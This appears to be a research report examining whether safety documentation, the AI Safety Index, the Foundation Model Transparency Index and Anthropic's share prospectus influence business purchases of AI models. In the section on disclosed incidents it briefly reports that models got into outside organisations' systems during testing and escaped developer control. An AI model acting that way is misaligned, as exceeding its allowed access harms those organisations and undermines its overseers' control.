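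Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two legal designations. In August, a federal judge in California found that one was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That designation restricts the military's use of Claude and defence contractors' use of it in Pentagon work (Press Rundown, 2026, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*). Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

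Anthropic clearly lost business here because of its position on safety. But the dispute was about what the customer could do with the model, not Anthropic's test results, and would have arisen even with a longer system card or none at all. The case also doesn't suggest that careful testing deters the military. Until the dispute, the Pentagon had relied on Claude more than on Grok, partly because many in the industry considered Claude more reliable, as analysts told the Journal.

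The document closest to the dispute is Anthropic's usage policy, the type of document OMB lists first of four. The Pentagon paid close attention to the policy's limits because they would have constrained its plans. A system card seldom constrains a buyer, who may learn from it that a model is worse at something than hoped but can still go ahead.

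## The AI Safety Index and the Foundation Model Transparency Index

No buyer seems to have said publicly that it uses the AI Safety Index, the best-known external lab rating, although such ratings are so quick to read that they ought to be the easiest way for safety to influence a purchase. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is more promising, because developers that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on it as the rest. If their customers caused that gap, business buyers may have more influence than the hospitals and agencies in the previous sections.

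### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the fourth edition of a report card that the nonprofit issues about twice a year. It grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous abilities, and outside testing before release |
| Current harms | 9 | Scores on safety benchmarks, user privacy, safety incidents, military use |
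| Safety frameworks | 4 | How the company identifies, measures and limits severe risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Published system prompts, reports to governments, lobbying on AI laws |

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, 2026. Most of it was public, such as system cards, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also surveyed the nine companies, five of which responded. They then gave all the evidence to seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode.

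Each expert gives letter grades in the domains they know well. The grades follow an absolute standard, so every company could get an A. Within a domain, each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the letters into numbers on the American college scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is zero. It averages the experts' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

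The four indicators on existential safety together count as much as the nine on current harms, though most buyers would probably care more about current harms.

### The Summer 2026 grades

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
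| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

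The AI Safety Index seems to round overall scores down to the nearest letter grade. A B- requires 2.7 points and a C+ requires 2.3, so Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points, OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. With ordinary rounding, all three would have received the higher grade, and the headline of eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) would have been false. OpenAI had a C+ in the previous edition, so its drop to a C could reflect a very small change in score.

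The gaps between groups of companies are more reliable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are within 0.65 points of each other, and Meta is another 0.69 points behind. Low marks for existential safety reduce every company's overall score but don't change the order of the top three. Without that domain, Anthropic would have a B-, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C.

The experts' comments were harsher than the leading companies' grades suggest. No company had tested the model under review in a human uplift trial, which measures how much an AI helps people cause serious harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that some outside testing finished only after its staff had been using the model widely.

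The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development if their models became too dangerous. Some of the newer commitments depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this finding. It should also interest buyers reassured by a frontier safety framework, because a developer can rewrite its framework at any time without the buyer's agreement, which it can't do with a signed contract.

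### What the grades leave out

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges weaknesses in its evidence. It can't verify what companies say about themselves, so it assumes their official reports are true. When a company publishes little, the experts can't easily tell whether it does little safety work or just discloses little of it. They also can't assess how well a company protects its models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this.

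One expert called the current-harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm" because it relies heavily on benchmarks. Another complained of "safety-washing", in which companies market their products as safer than the alternatives despite differing only marginally on the largest risks. If that is right, a buyer who picks the company with the best grade gets little extra protection against those risks.

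A few indicators have almost nothing to do with a customer's needs. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

Other public scorecards aren't fully independent of the AI Safety Index. SaferAI, a nonprofit, rates companies' safety frameworks, and the index uses its indicators and evidence for that domain. The index also uses the record of safety research kept by AI Lab Watch, a website that Zach Stein-Perlman last updated in September 2025. If three scorecards agree, a buyer might be counting some of the same evidence three times. Stein-Perlman's other site, AI Safety Claims, examines what companies say about the safety of their models. eWeek also mentions an April 2026 assessment from UC Berkeley, which compared four developers with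 recommended risk-management practices and called for stronger documentation and controls.

### A company's grade and the choice of a product

If the insurer from the earlier example used the index to choose its assistant, it would be relying on evidence that stops on June 3, before Anthropic released Fable 5 and its two successors. The C+ for risk assessment therefore applies to a model that the insurer probably wouldn't buy today.

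The overall grade also combines things that the insurer might want to keep apart. Krishan (2026), *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, a journalist's newsletter, uses Anthropic as its main example. Anthropic came first in the index, but the panel criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to the strike on a girls' school in Iran that killed about 120 children. Some customers would consider this a reason to avoid Anthropic and others would consider it irrelevant to their purchase, but neither group can get the information it needs from an overall grade of C+.

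Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall in the AI Safety Index, but both score clearly higher than Meta on current harms, the domain closest to how a product behaves. The index doesn't cover Amazon, Cohere, IBM or Microsoft, which many businesses buy AI from.

The index can still help buyers, because a customer stays with a supplier for longer than it stays with a model. The supplier's habits are likely to outlast any one model, such as whether it lets outsiders test its models, admits to incidents, and protects employees who report problems. A trial on 200 old claim files can't reveal these habits. eWeek takes roughly this view, and considers the index more useful for judging a supplier's governance than for ranking products.

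The reply is most convincing for the lowest-graded companies. xAI got an F for current harms partly because of reports that people had used Grok to create sexualised images of others, including minors. Any business that had built Grok into its own product would have wanted to know how seriously xAI took such problems.

But conduct can change quickly too. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth. There doesn't seem to be a study of whether customers of highly graded developers have fewer incidents, which is what the insurer would most like to know. The grades probably justify questioning a supplier with an F more closely, but they are much less useful for choosing between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which is the choice many large buyers face.

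### Who cites the AI Safety Index

A few web and news searches found no named buyer, supplier questionnaire or investor policy that cites the AI Safety Index. The searches didn't cover public tenders systematically, so some examples may exist. Companies also rarely publish their reasons for choosing a supplier, so a grade could influence a shortlist without anyone citing it publicly.

Still, questionnaires are often public, and a question about an outside grade would take one line. The ACLU form, the most demanding of the corporate questionnaires described earlier, asks who evaluated the system for bias and whether they had financial ties to its makers. The ACLU clearly values independent judgment, but its form doesn't mention either index.

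The closest case involving investors is a shareholder campaign at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the world's largest sovereign wealth fund was backing a call for more oversight of Google's AI contracts with governments. The investors wanted Alphabet to report on how gaps in its governance could let customers use its products for surveillance, censorship and profiling. They didn't expect to win the vote, but hoped the pressure would lead to a meaningful review. So some investors press a developer about its conduct, but this complaint was about particular contracts and customers' data and didn't depend on a letter grade.

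The Future of Life Institute didn't design its AI Safety Index mainly for buyers. When it published an early edition, *AI Safety Index* (2024), its president, Max Tegmark, said the purpose was to give the public a clear picture of where the companies stand. In the 2026 edition, the institute says it particularly values feedback from regulators and policy professionals. It could attract more buyers by publishing a separate grade for the indicators that affect customers, such as privacy, incidents and outside testing.

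US agencies bought Grok despite warnings far more specific than a letter grade, so even a buyer who knows that a developer received an F may not act on it.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The other well-known index measures how much developers disclose, which is a narrower question than how safe they are. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 are "upstream" and concern how the company built its model, including the training data, computing power and cost. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards. The other 36 are "downstream" and concern how people use the model and what rules apply to them.

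The Foundation Model Transparency Index asked 23 companies to report on their own practices, and seven did. Its researchers wrote reports for six more from public information, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then respond, which raised scores by about ten points on average.

| Company | Score out of 100 | Main customers | Who wrote the report |
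|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Businesses | Company |
| Writer | 72 | Businesses | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Businesses | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | Both | Researchers |
| Google | 41 | Both | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | Businesses | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | Both | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Both | Researchers |
| Meta | 31 | Consumers | Company |
| Alibaba | 26 | Both | Researchers |
| Mistral | 18 | Both | Researchers |
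| Midjourney | 14 | Consumers | Researchers |
| xAI | 14 | Both | Researchers |

The Foundation Model Transparency Index awards points for disclosure, so a developer that publishes poor results on a safety test earns the same point as one that publishes excellent results. IBM's score of 95 means that a buyer can find out a great deal about IBM's Granite model, but the buyer still has to decide whether Granite is any good.

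Some of the indicators would be useful in a vendor review. For example, one covers whether the developer explains how it numbers its model versions and when it retires them. Six of the 13 companies don't, including Amazon and Meta, which matters to a customer whose product could break when the model changes. All 13 publish their terms of use, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their model's risks before release and published the results when they released it.

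Transparency probably declined between 2024 and 2025, but much less than the headline scores imply. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40.7, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the whole field, also reports a decline. But the 2025 Transparency Index replaced more than half of the indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, whose average is 21.5. Among the nine companies scored in both years, seven scored lower, and the group's average fell by only five or six points, from about 55 to 49.

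The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers contacted them also fell, from 74% to 30% in a year, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

The researchers behind the Foundation Model Transparency Index want it to influence customers and investors as well as policymakers and journalists. Policymakers seem to have responded most. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* says the team hoped the index would motivate companies and guide regulation when they launched it in 2023. The 2025 paper reports that the first edition contributed to the European Union's transparency rules for general-purpose AI and a bill in the US Congress, but it gives no similar example of the index influencing a customer.

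### Do business customers demand openness?

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 29 for the other nine. They earned about five times as many points as the others on the upstream indicators. The researchers counted a developer as a business seller if it offers its model to programmers but has no consumer app.

Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers could explain the gap. A company that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of its risks, so it may want to know what data went into the model and how the developer tested it. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday has little use for this information. IBM evidently sees a market for openness, because it warns businesses in its advertising about models trained on pirated data.

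Chance alone is an unlikely explanation. There are 715 ways to choose four companies out of the 13, and only three of them produce an average as high as 68. The more serious worry is that the four business sellers differ from the others in some way that has nothing to do with their customers. The published scores allow a few rough checks:

| Companies compared | Average of business sellers | Average of other developers |
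|---|---|---|
| All 13 | 68 (4 companies) | 29 (9 companies) |
| All except IBM | 59 (3) | 29 (9) |
| Only those with open models | 81 (2) | 30 (3) |
| Only those with closed models | 56 (2) | 28 (6) |
| Only those that wrote their own reports | 68 (4) | 36 (3) |

Even without IBM's very high score, the other three business sellers average twice as much as the rest. Business sellers also lead among both open and closed developers, so open models don't explain the gap. An open model is one that anybody can download and run, and developers of open models tend to disclose more.

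The reports are a bigger problem. A company that writes its own can disclose facts that outsiders couldn't find, and companies that did so scored about twice as high as those that didn't. Comparing only the companies that wrote their own reports still leaves a gap of 32 points, but it doesn't correct for how the business sellers entered the sample, since all four volunteered. The six companies that the researchers scored without a report all sell to consumers, or to both consumers and businesses. A secretive business seller could therefore have stayed out of the index by declining to take part, but xAI would have been scored anyway.

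Several companies declined, including Cohere and Microsoft. One company, unnamed in the paper, replied that this type of transparency "is not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies". That is nearly the opposite of the theory that business customers demand openness. If the index had included three more companies that sell to businesses, each scoring 20, the group's average would have dropped from 68 to about 47.

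The index's 2023 scores also count against the theory. The researchers collected all the information themselves that year, so no company could gain by writing its own report. Amazon scored 12, the lowest of the ten companies, and AI21 Labs scored 25. Meta, which sells to consumers, came first with 54. If business customers had been pushing their suppliers to publish more, Amazon and AI21 Labs shouldn't have been near the bottom.

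The scores of AI21 Labs and Writer rose sharply in 2024, when the researchers began asking companies for reports. Roughly half of the two companies' points came from information they had never published before, and the researchers' request seems to have prompted them to publish it. Customers may already have had some of this information in private, and they may have become more demanding after 2023, but the timing fits the change in method better than a change in customer demand.

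### Openness about data and openness about safety

The gap between companies that sell to businesses and the rest depends heavily on the topic. The paper gives each company's results on 26 of the upstream indicators, which cover training data and computing power, and on ten indicators about the model's risks and the safeguards against them. Of everything in the index, these ten are closest to what a system card contains.

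| Company | Training data and computing (out of 26) | Risks and safeguards (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 26 | 9 |
| Writer | 18 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 13 | 6 |
| Amazon | 3 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 3 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 7 |
| Google | 5 | 3 |
| Average of the other six | 3.2 | 0.7 |

Anthropic and OpenAI both scored higher on risks and safeguards than three of the four business-focused sellers. So even if business customers get more openness from their suppliers, it seems to be mostly about training data and computing, not safety tests.

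This would make sense if customers mainly fear lawsuits. Before publishing anything a model wrote, a company might reasonably want to know whether its supplier trained the model on pirated books. The ACLU questionnaire has a similar emphasis, with 11 of its 53 questions about training data and four more about the environmental effects of building the model. The Transparency Index could help the ACLU predict which suppliers will answer, since ten of the 13 companies publish no figures on energy, carbon or water use. But no other buyer described so far asks for nearly this much detail about how a model was built.

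Amazon fits the theory least well. It sells its models mainly to businesses, yet it scored 3 out of 26 on training data and computing, no better than the average for developers that mainly serve other customers. Its disclosures look more like those of a very large technology company than those of a business supplier, since its answers match Google's on 82 of the 100 indicators and IBM's on only 44.

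The cost of a model may explain its developer's openness better than the type of customer does. IBM estimated its model's cost at about $10 million, and Writer estimated $7 million to $8 million. Leading developers spend far more, and the makers of the models that probably took the most computing power disclose the least about it. These developers have more to protect. Google told the researchers that exact computing figures could reveal trade secrets. Training data also poses a legal risk, as Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of a copyright case shows. IBM and Writer have less to lose by being open, and they can use openness to stand out against much better-known competitors.

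Some business customers probably value openness, and IBM's advertising suggests that it wins at least some sales that way. But the index can't separate the influence of these customers from the effects of size, volunteering and strategy. A better test would follow one developer as businesses came to account for more of its revenue, using the same indicators every year. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI would be good candidates because they sell to both businesses and consumers.

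### Why the largest developers stay in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that works on AI safety. All five rank in the middle of the Transparency Index, with scores from 31 to 46. Wan and colleagues found no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose. They suspect that large developers want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one.

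This is a plausible guess about motives. A developer that published its training data would expose itself to lawsuits and help its competitors, and it might not gain any customers. Publishing a usage policy has almost no drawbacks. The five companies' scores are consistent with this guess. They are lower than the other eight companies' scores on upstream indicators and slightly higher on downstream ones, many of which give points for written policies.

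The same team's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025) offers another explanation, attributing the scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, and less to industry-wide incentives. IBM's score of 95 shows that a large, established company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business. The two explanations are compatible if the market neither punishes openness severely nor rewards it much, which leaves the decision to each company's management.

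The risk of a low rank does not always lead companies to disclose more. Meta's score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 60 to 31 in one year, and xAI came joint last. In 2026, xAI also failed to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time since the AI Safety Index began.

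## Anthropic's prospectus and the claim that safety attracts businesses

Anthropic's executives have often argued that its work on safety wins business customers. The company is more cautious in its share prospectus, where a false statement could lead to lawsuits. There it warns that it could lose customers if it lost its reputation for safety, but it does not say how many customers chose it because of that reputation.

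### The argument that safety sells

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, presents the commercial value of safety as something the company discovered. He and six other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic partly because they thought OpenAI cared too much about products and too little about safety. *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, a Fortune profile (Kahn, 2025), reports that Amodei and his colleagues soon found "synergies" between safety research and models that would appeal to companies. "Businesses value trust and reliability," Amodei told the magazine.

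Anthropic's safety research could plausibly make its models more useful to businesses. Anthropic studies how to make a model follow people's instructions and intentions because it believes a very powerful model that failed to do so would be dangerous. A bank also needs its chatbot to follow instructions, such as never discussing one customer's account with another. Safeguards that make it harder to extract instructions for a biological weapon may also make it harder to extract company secrets. Kahn reports that many enterprise customers think Anthropic's methods have made it harder to get Claude to break its rules.

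Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas and used to lead its sales, hardly separates safety from reliability. She says many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to work, and that they ask whether it makes things up and whether it follows their instructions. A customer could answer both questions in a product trial without knowing that Anthropic has a frontier safety framework.

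Amodei also argues that selling to businesses gives Anthropic better incentives. Consumer companies tend to rely on advertising, he says, which rewards them for making products addictive. That may be a good reason for a cautious developer to seek business customers, but it doesn't show that caution attracts them.

Anthropic made this argument to investors shortly before its shares began trading in November 2026. Amodei told Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, that "we're very paranoid" about safety, according to Digital Journal's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture* (2026). The bank hosted the event and, as one of the lead underwriters, was helping to sell the shares.

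*Meet the father of Claude*, published by the investor site inter.capital, makes a stronger claim than Anthropic does. It says Anthropic's legal structure and steady output of safety research have made it the "default choice" in finance, law, defence and health care, where, it says, buyers screen suppliers for governance. The site offers no support for this claim, which, if true, would be the best evidence yet that safety documents affect purchases. Defence is also an odd example, because the Pentagon had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from national security systems months before the company filed for its share sale. The site also ranks coding ahead of safety among Claude's selling points.

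OpenAI and Google don't seem to have claimed as directly that safety research brings them business. When OpenAI disputed a survey that put Anthropic ahead among enterprises, it cited its more than 1 million business customers. IBM's advertisements about models trained on pirated data are closer to such a claim, though they appeal to customers' fear of lawsuits.

### What Anthropic told investors

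A company has to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it can sell shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, contains the prospectus for investors. US law lets investors sue if such a document misstates an important fact or leaves out one they needed, so it should be more trustworthy than a magazine interview.

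How much the law helps depends on what a sentence asserts. In one of its risk factors, Anthropic says that "to the extent enterprises are attracted" by its "safety-focused positioning", it could lose customers if they stopped seeing it as safety-focused. This would be true whether every customer or almost none had chosen Claude for its safety, so readers can't learn from it whether safety attracts businesses.

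Companies also have a reason to list every risk they can think of, since they can be sued for omitting one and lose little by including too many. Anthropic's warnings fill about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A single warning is therefore unlikely to show conclusively why customers buy.

The warning is still weak evidence that some customers care about safety, because Anthropic's lawyers probably wouldn't have written it if nobody at the company believed that.

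Elsewhere the filing gives more positive reasons for choosing Claude. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, picks out two: Anthropic builds Claude to follow written rules about safety and honesty, and Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. A company could get into trouble if a cost figure like this were wrong. The statement about rules describes how Anthropic makes Claude and would be accurate even if customers had never heard of the rules.

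The filing also suggests that a position on safety can drive customers away. Nolan reports that it warns the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts.

Anthropic states on the cover of its prospectus that it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose, in this case the responsible development of AI. There would be much less to balance if safety work always paid for itself. Mowshowitz (2026), who reads the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks that Anthropic plays down how much it is willing to give up for safety. That would make sense in a document meant to sell shares, and it is another reason not to treat the filing as a neutral account of what safety costs or earns.

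### Coding, new models and price

In the Fortune profile, Kahn concludes that Claude has been winning enterprise customers "largely because it performs better than rivals" at tasks those customers care about, above all coding. The profile's headline, however, credits safety with helping Anthropic win over big business.

Market shares fit this explanation. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, published survey results in 2025 that gave Anthropic about a third of the enterprise market, OpenAI 25% and Google about 20%. For coding alone, inter.capital cites 42% to 54% for Claude and about 21% for OpenAI. If the figures are comparable, Anthropic's share outside coding must be below a third. A reputation for safety ought to help at least as much with medical records or insurance claims as with code, yet Anthropic's lead is largest in code. The comparison is rough because the figures may come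 from different surveys, and Menlo gains if Anthropic looks popular.

The spending figures also support this. Rijo reports, citing the filing, that 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000, while users of Claude's enterprise plan who don't write code spend less than $75 a month on average.

According to Anthropic's filing, models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of third-quarter revenue. Kedrosky (2026), in *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1*, sees this as a sign of a "race against churn", in which Anthropic has to keep renewing its product to keep its customers. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, also sees new models as the key to growth.

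The figure doesn't rule out safety as a motive, though, because it shows which Claude models customers were using but not why they had chosen Claude. A hospital group that picked Anthropic for its caution in 2024 and upgraded to every new model would count towards the 80%, and so would a software company that became a customer in August because of a coding benchmark. The figure does suggest that customers move to new models fast, and that few can have studied a system card as long as Fable 5's before their staff started using the model.

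Anthropic's growth in the third quarter is a better test of the two explanations. Revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, according to Mowshowitz. Together with the $16.3 billion that Rijo gives for the first half of the year, this implies that revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter, so growth slowed considerably in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals', and mentions that people disliked several Opus models and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. If customers had come mainly for Anthropic's reputation, a few disappointing models should have mattered less.

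He also mentions problems with data retention on Fable and claims that usage dips in the summer. Vendor reviewers routinely ask about data retention, so those problems may have put off some customers who had no doubts about Claude's safety.

Price matters more as bills grow. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, June 2026) quoted Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, calling the risk that enterprises switch to cheaper models "existential and, frankly, escalating". Kedrosky notes that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage. These customers can move some of their work to a cheaper model without cancelling anything. Kahn said that in late 2025 most enterprises would still pay extra for slightly better accuracy on essential tasks, but that this could change as the performance gap between models narrowed. If it did narrow, a reputation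 for safety might count for more, because buyers would have fewer other reasons to prefer one developer.

Convenience probably helped Anthropic too. Amazon built Claude deeply into its cloud service, the world's largest, so many companies could use Claude with data they already kept there. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on enterprise customers. Spending years building what businesses want would be expected to increase a company's sales to them, regardless of what it does about catastrophic risks.

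### What customers say they value

A business might call Claude "safe" for several reasons. It might have read Anthropic's safety documents and found them convincing. It might have heard that Anthropic is careful, perhaps from people who read the documents. Or it might have used Claude for six months and found that the model follows instructions and rarely invents facts. Anthropic gets the sale in each case, but only a customer that reads the documents would notice if the next system card were less detailed.

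Kahn gives the best collection of customers' reasons:

| Company | Reason for choosing Claude | What this seems to reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | Its own customers, especially in finance and health care, felt that Claude was more secure | Reputation or reliable behaviour |
| Figma | Consistently impressive code for a tool that builds working apps from written instructions | Coding ability |
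| IBM | Works well with IBM's own code libraries, including in old languages such as COBOL | Coding ability |
| Novo Nordisk | Cut the time to compile a clinical trial report from at least 12 weeks to at most 15 minutes | Performance on the task |
| Microsoft | Better than OpenAI's models at spreadsheets and presentations | Performance on the task |

Only the Salesforce example supports the claim that safety attracts businesses. Nick Johnston, who leads the company's technology partnerships, says that customers pushed Salesforce towards a closer relationship with Anthropic. This is good evidence that something swayed the customers enough to change what a large supplier did, but Johnston doesn't say what it was. They may have tested Claude, seen one of the independent safety benchmarks that Kahn says support their view, or just picked up an impression. Johnston's job is to look after partners,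 so he had little reason to play down Claude's appeal.

The other four companies don't mention safety, though they may have cared about it. A wrong number in a clinical trial report could cause Novo Nordisk serious trouble, so the company is unlikely to have kept a fast system that made such mistakes. Companies may also treat safety as a minimum, dropping any model that seems too risky, choosing the best performer among the rest, and then telling a journalist about the performance. Five examples from one article can't show how common this is.

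No available survey seems to separate these motives. Menlo's figures show how many companies bought, but not why. The same is true of spending data from the payments company Ramp, which put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April 2026. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* comes a little closer. It reports a survey of 820 decision makers in the first half of 2026, in which 55% named reliability and hallucinations as a top challenge in adopting AI and 53% named privacy and security. So buyers do worry about how models behave, but the survey asked about adopting AI in general. A buyer who fears hallucinations could respond by running a longer trial, having staff check the output, or picking the most capable model.

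### A late card, weaker pledges and disclosed incidents

If business customers value a developer's safety practices, some should react when those practices get worse. They had three opportunities to do so in 2025 and 2026.

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card in spring 2025, no business customer seems to have complained publicly or stopped using the model. This fits the techUK workshop's finding that buyers rarely request model cards. However, a cautious customer could have waited for the card before using the model, and nobody outside Google would have known.

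The next test was developers' retreat from their pledges to pause development, which the AI Safety Index's experts criticised in summer 2026. Again, no enterprise customer appears to have objected in public. The three developers with the highest grades had all retreated, so an unhappy customer would have had little reason to leave Anthropic for OpenAI, for example. The silence therefore shows that customers didn't punish the industry as a whole, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do if only one developer had broken its promise.

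Customers had more obvious reasons to worry about incidents. By October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that models had got into outside organisations' systems during testing, according to Wallstreetcn's Chinese-language report on Dimon's warning about AI risk (2026). Dimon said that AI risks had grown tenfold since Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, mainly because AI was exposing software flaws, and that the trouble agents could cause was a real concern. But he also said the right response was to get to work on the problem. The following month, his bank, JPMorgan, hosted Amodei's event for investors. The bank was earning fees from the share sale, so this doesn't show how it behaves as a buyer of AI, but one of the most prominent people warning about AI risk was evidently still happy to do business with Anthropic.

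Nvidia may be an exception. Wallstreetcn reported in a September 15 headline that the chipmaker had restricted the use of Anthropic's models, calling this a backlash but giving no reason in the headline. Safety could have been the reason, but there are other possibilities. Nvidia's chief executive had already clashed with Anthropic over its support for limits on chip exports to China, and Nvidia might simply have wanted to keep data about its valuable designs away from an outside AI service.

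Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter was probably not mainly a delayed reaction to the incidents. OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents, so customers leaving Anthropic because of them would have had little reason to prefer OpenAI. Yet Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic struggled relative to OpenAI in that quarter.

Disclosing that a model had escaped its developer's control could also have driven some customers away, while others might have stayed because the developer admitted it. These effects would cancel out in total revenue.

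An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expects failures to become more damaging as AI agents gain access to real systems, and lists weaker enterprise trust and slower deployments among the possible consequences. This is plausible, since a company would surely react more strongly to an agent deleting its files than to reading about an incident at another company. But it is still a forecast, and the events of 2025 and 2026 include no clear example of a business customer leaving a developer over its safety practices.

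### The customer data that could settle it

Developers could find out much more than outsiders can. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on usage, so a worried customer can cut back within hours, and Anthropic could see the drop in its billing records. Suppose that in an ordinary month 2% of its 11,900 largest customers, or 238, cut their spending by half. If they acted independently, that number would typically vary by chance by about 15 in either direction. If an incident led another 0.5% to do the same, the 60 extra customers would be easy to see.

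Showing that the incident caused the change would be harder. A late model card always coincides with a new model, which attracts customers just as the missing card might put them off. Anthropic's frequent releases in 2026 also left few months without a release to use as a baseline. A fair test would compare customers who had reason to care about the incident, such as hospitals, with similar customers who didn't, and check whether the same difference appeared at a developer that had no incident.

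Spending data wouldn't reveal customers' motives either. To learn those, a developer would need its sales team's notes on lost deals, the questions customers sent after an incident, and any contract terms they requested. A record that an insurer had chosen a competitor because the system card was late would be direct evidence that the card had decided a sale. Ramp's payment data could help outsiders see whether businesses stopped paying a developer after an event, but not whether they had asked for its system card first.

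## Cloud platforms, insurers, government testers and chatbots that read for the buyer

A system card can affect a purchase even if the buyer never opens it, if someone else reads it and passes on a judgement. Car buyers rely on crash-test ratings without reading the test reports. Cloud platforms, rating firms, insurers, government testers and chatbots could do the same for AI buyers, but most of them run their own tests and make little use of developers' documents. The only figure for how often such judgements change the choice of supplier seems to be for chatbots, and it comes from a survey about business purchases in general.

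| Channel | What goes in | What the buyer sees | Effect on purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | The platform's own benchmark runs | Safety rankings beside quality and cost | Not reported |
| Rating firm | Tests, benchmarks and sometimes the model card | A grade or score | Not reported |
| AI insurance standard | An audit and tests of the finished product, plus some developer documents | A certificate, sometimes an insurance policy | One company obtained insurance; effect on its sales not reported |
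| EU documentation duty | The developer's own information | Usually nothing, unless the buyer builds on the model | Not reported |
| Government testers | Their own tests | Guidance and a place to try models, for federal agencies | GSA kept Grok off one platform but not off its price list |
| Chatbot | Public sources and whatever the buyer uploads | A written answer | 56% of surveyed users say they have dropped a supplier |

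### Safety rankings on Microsoft Foundry

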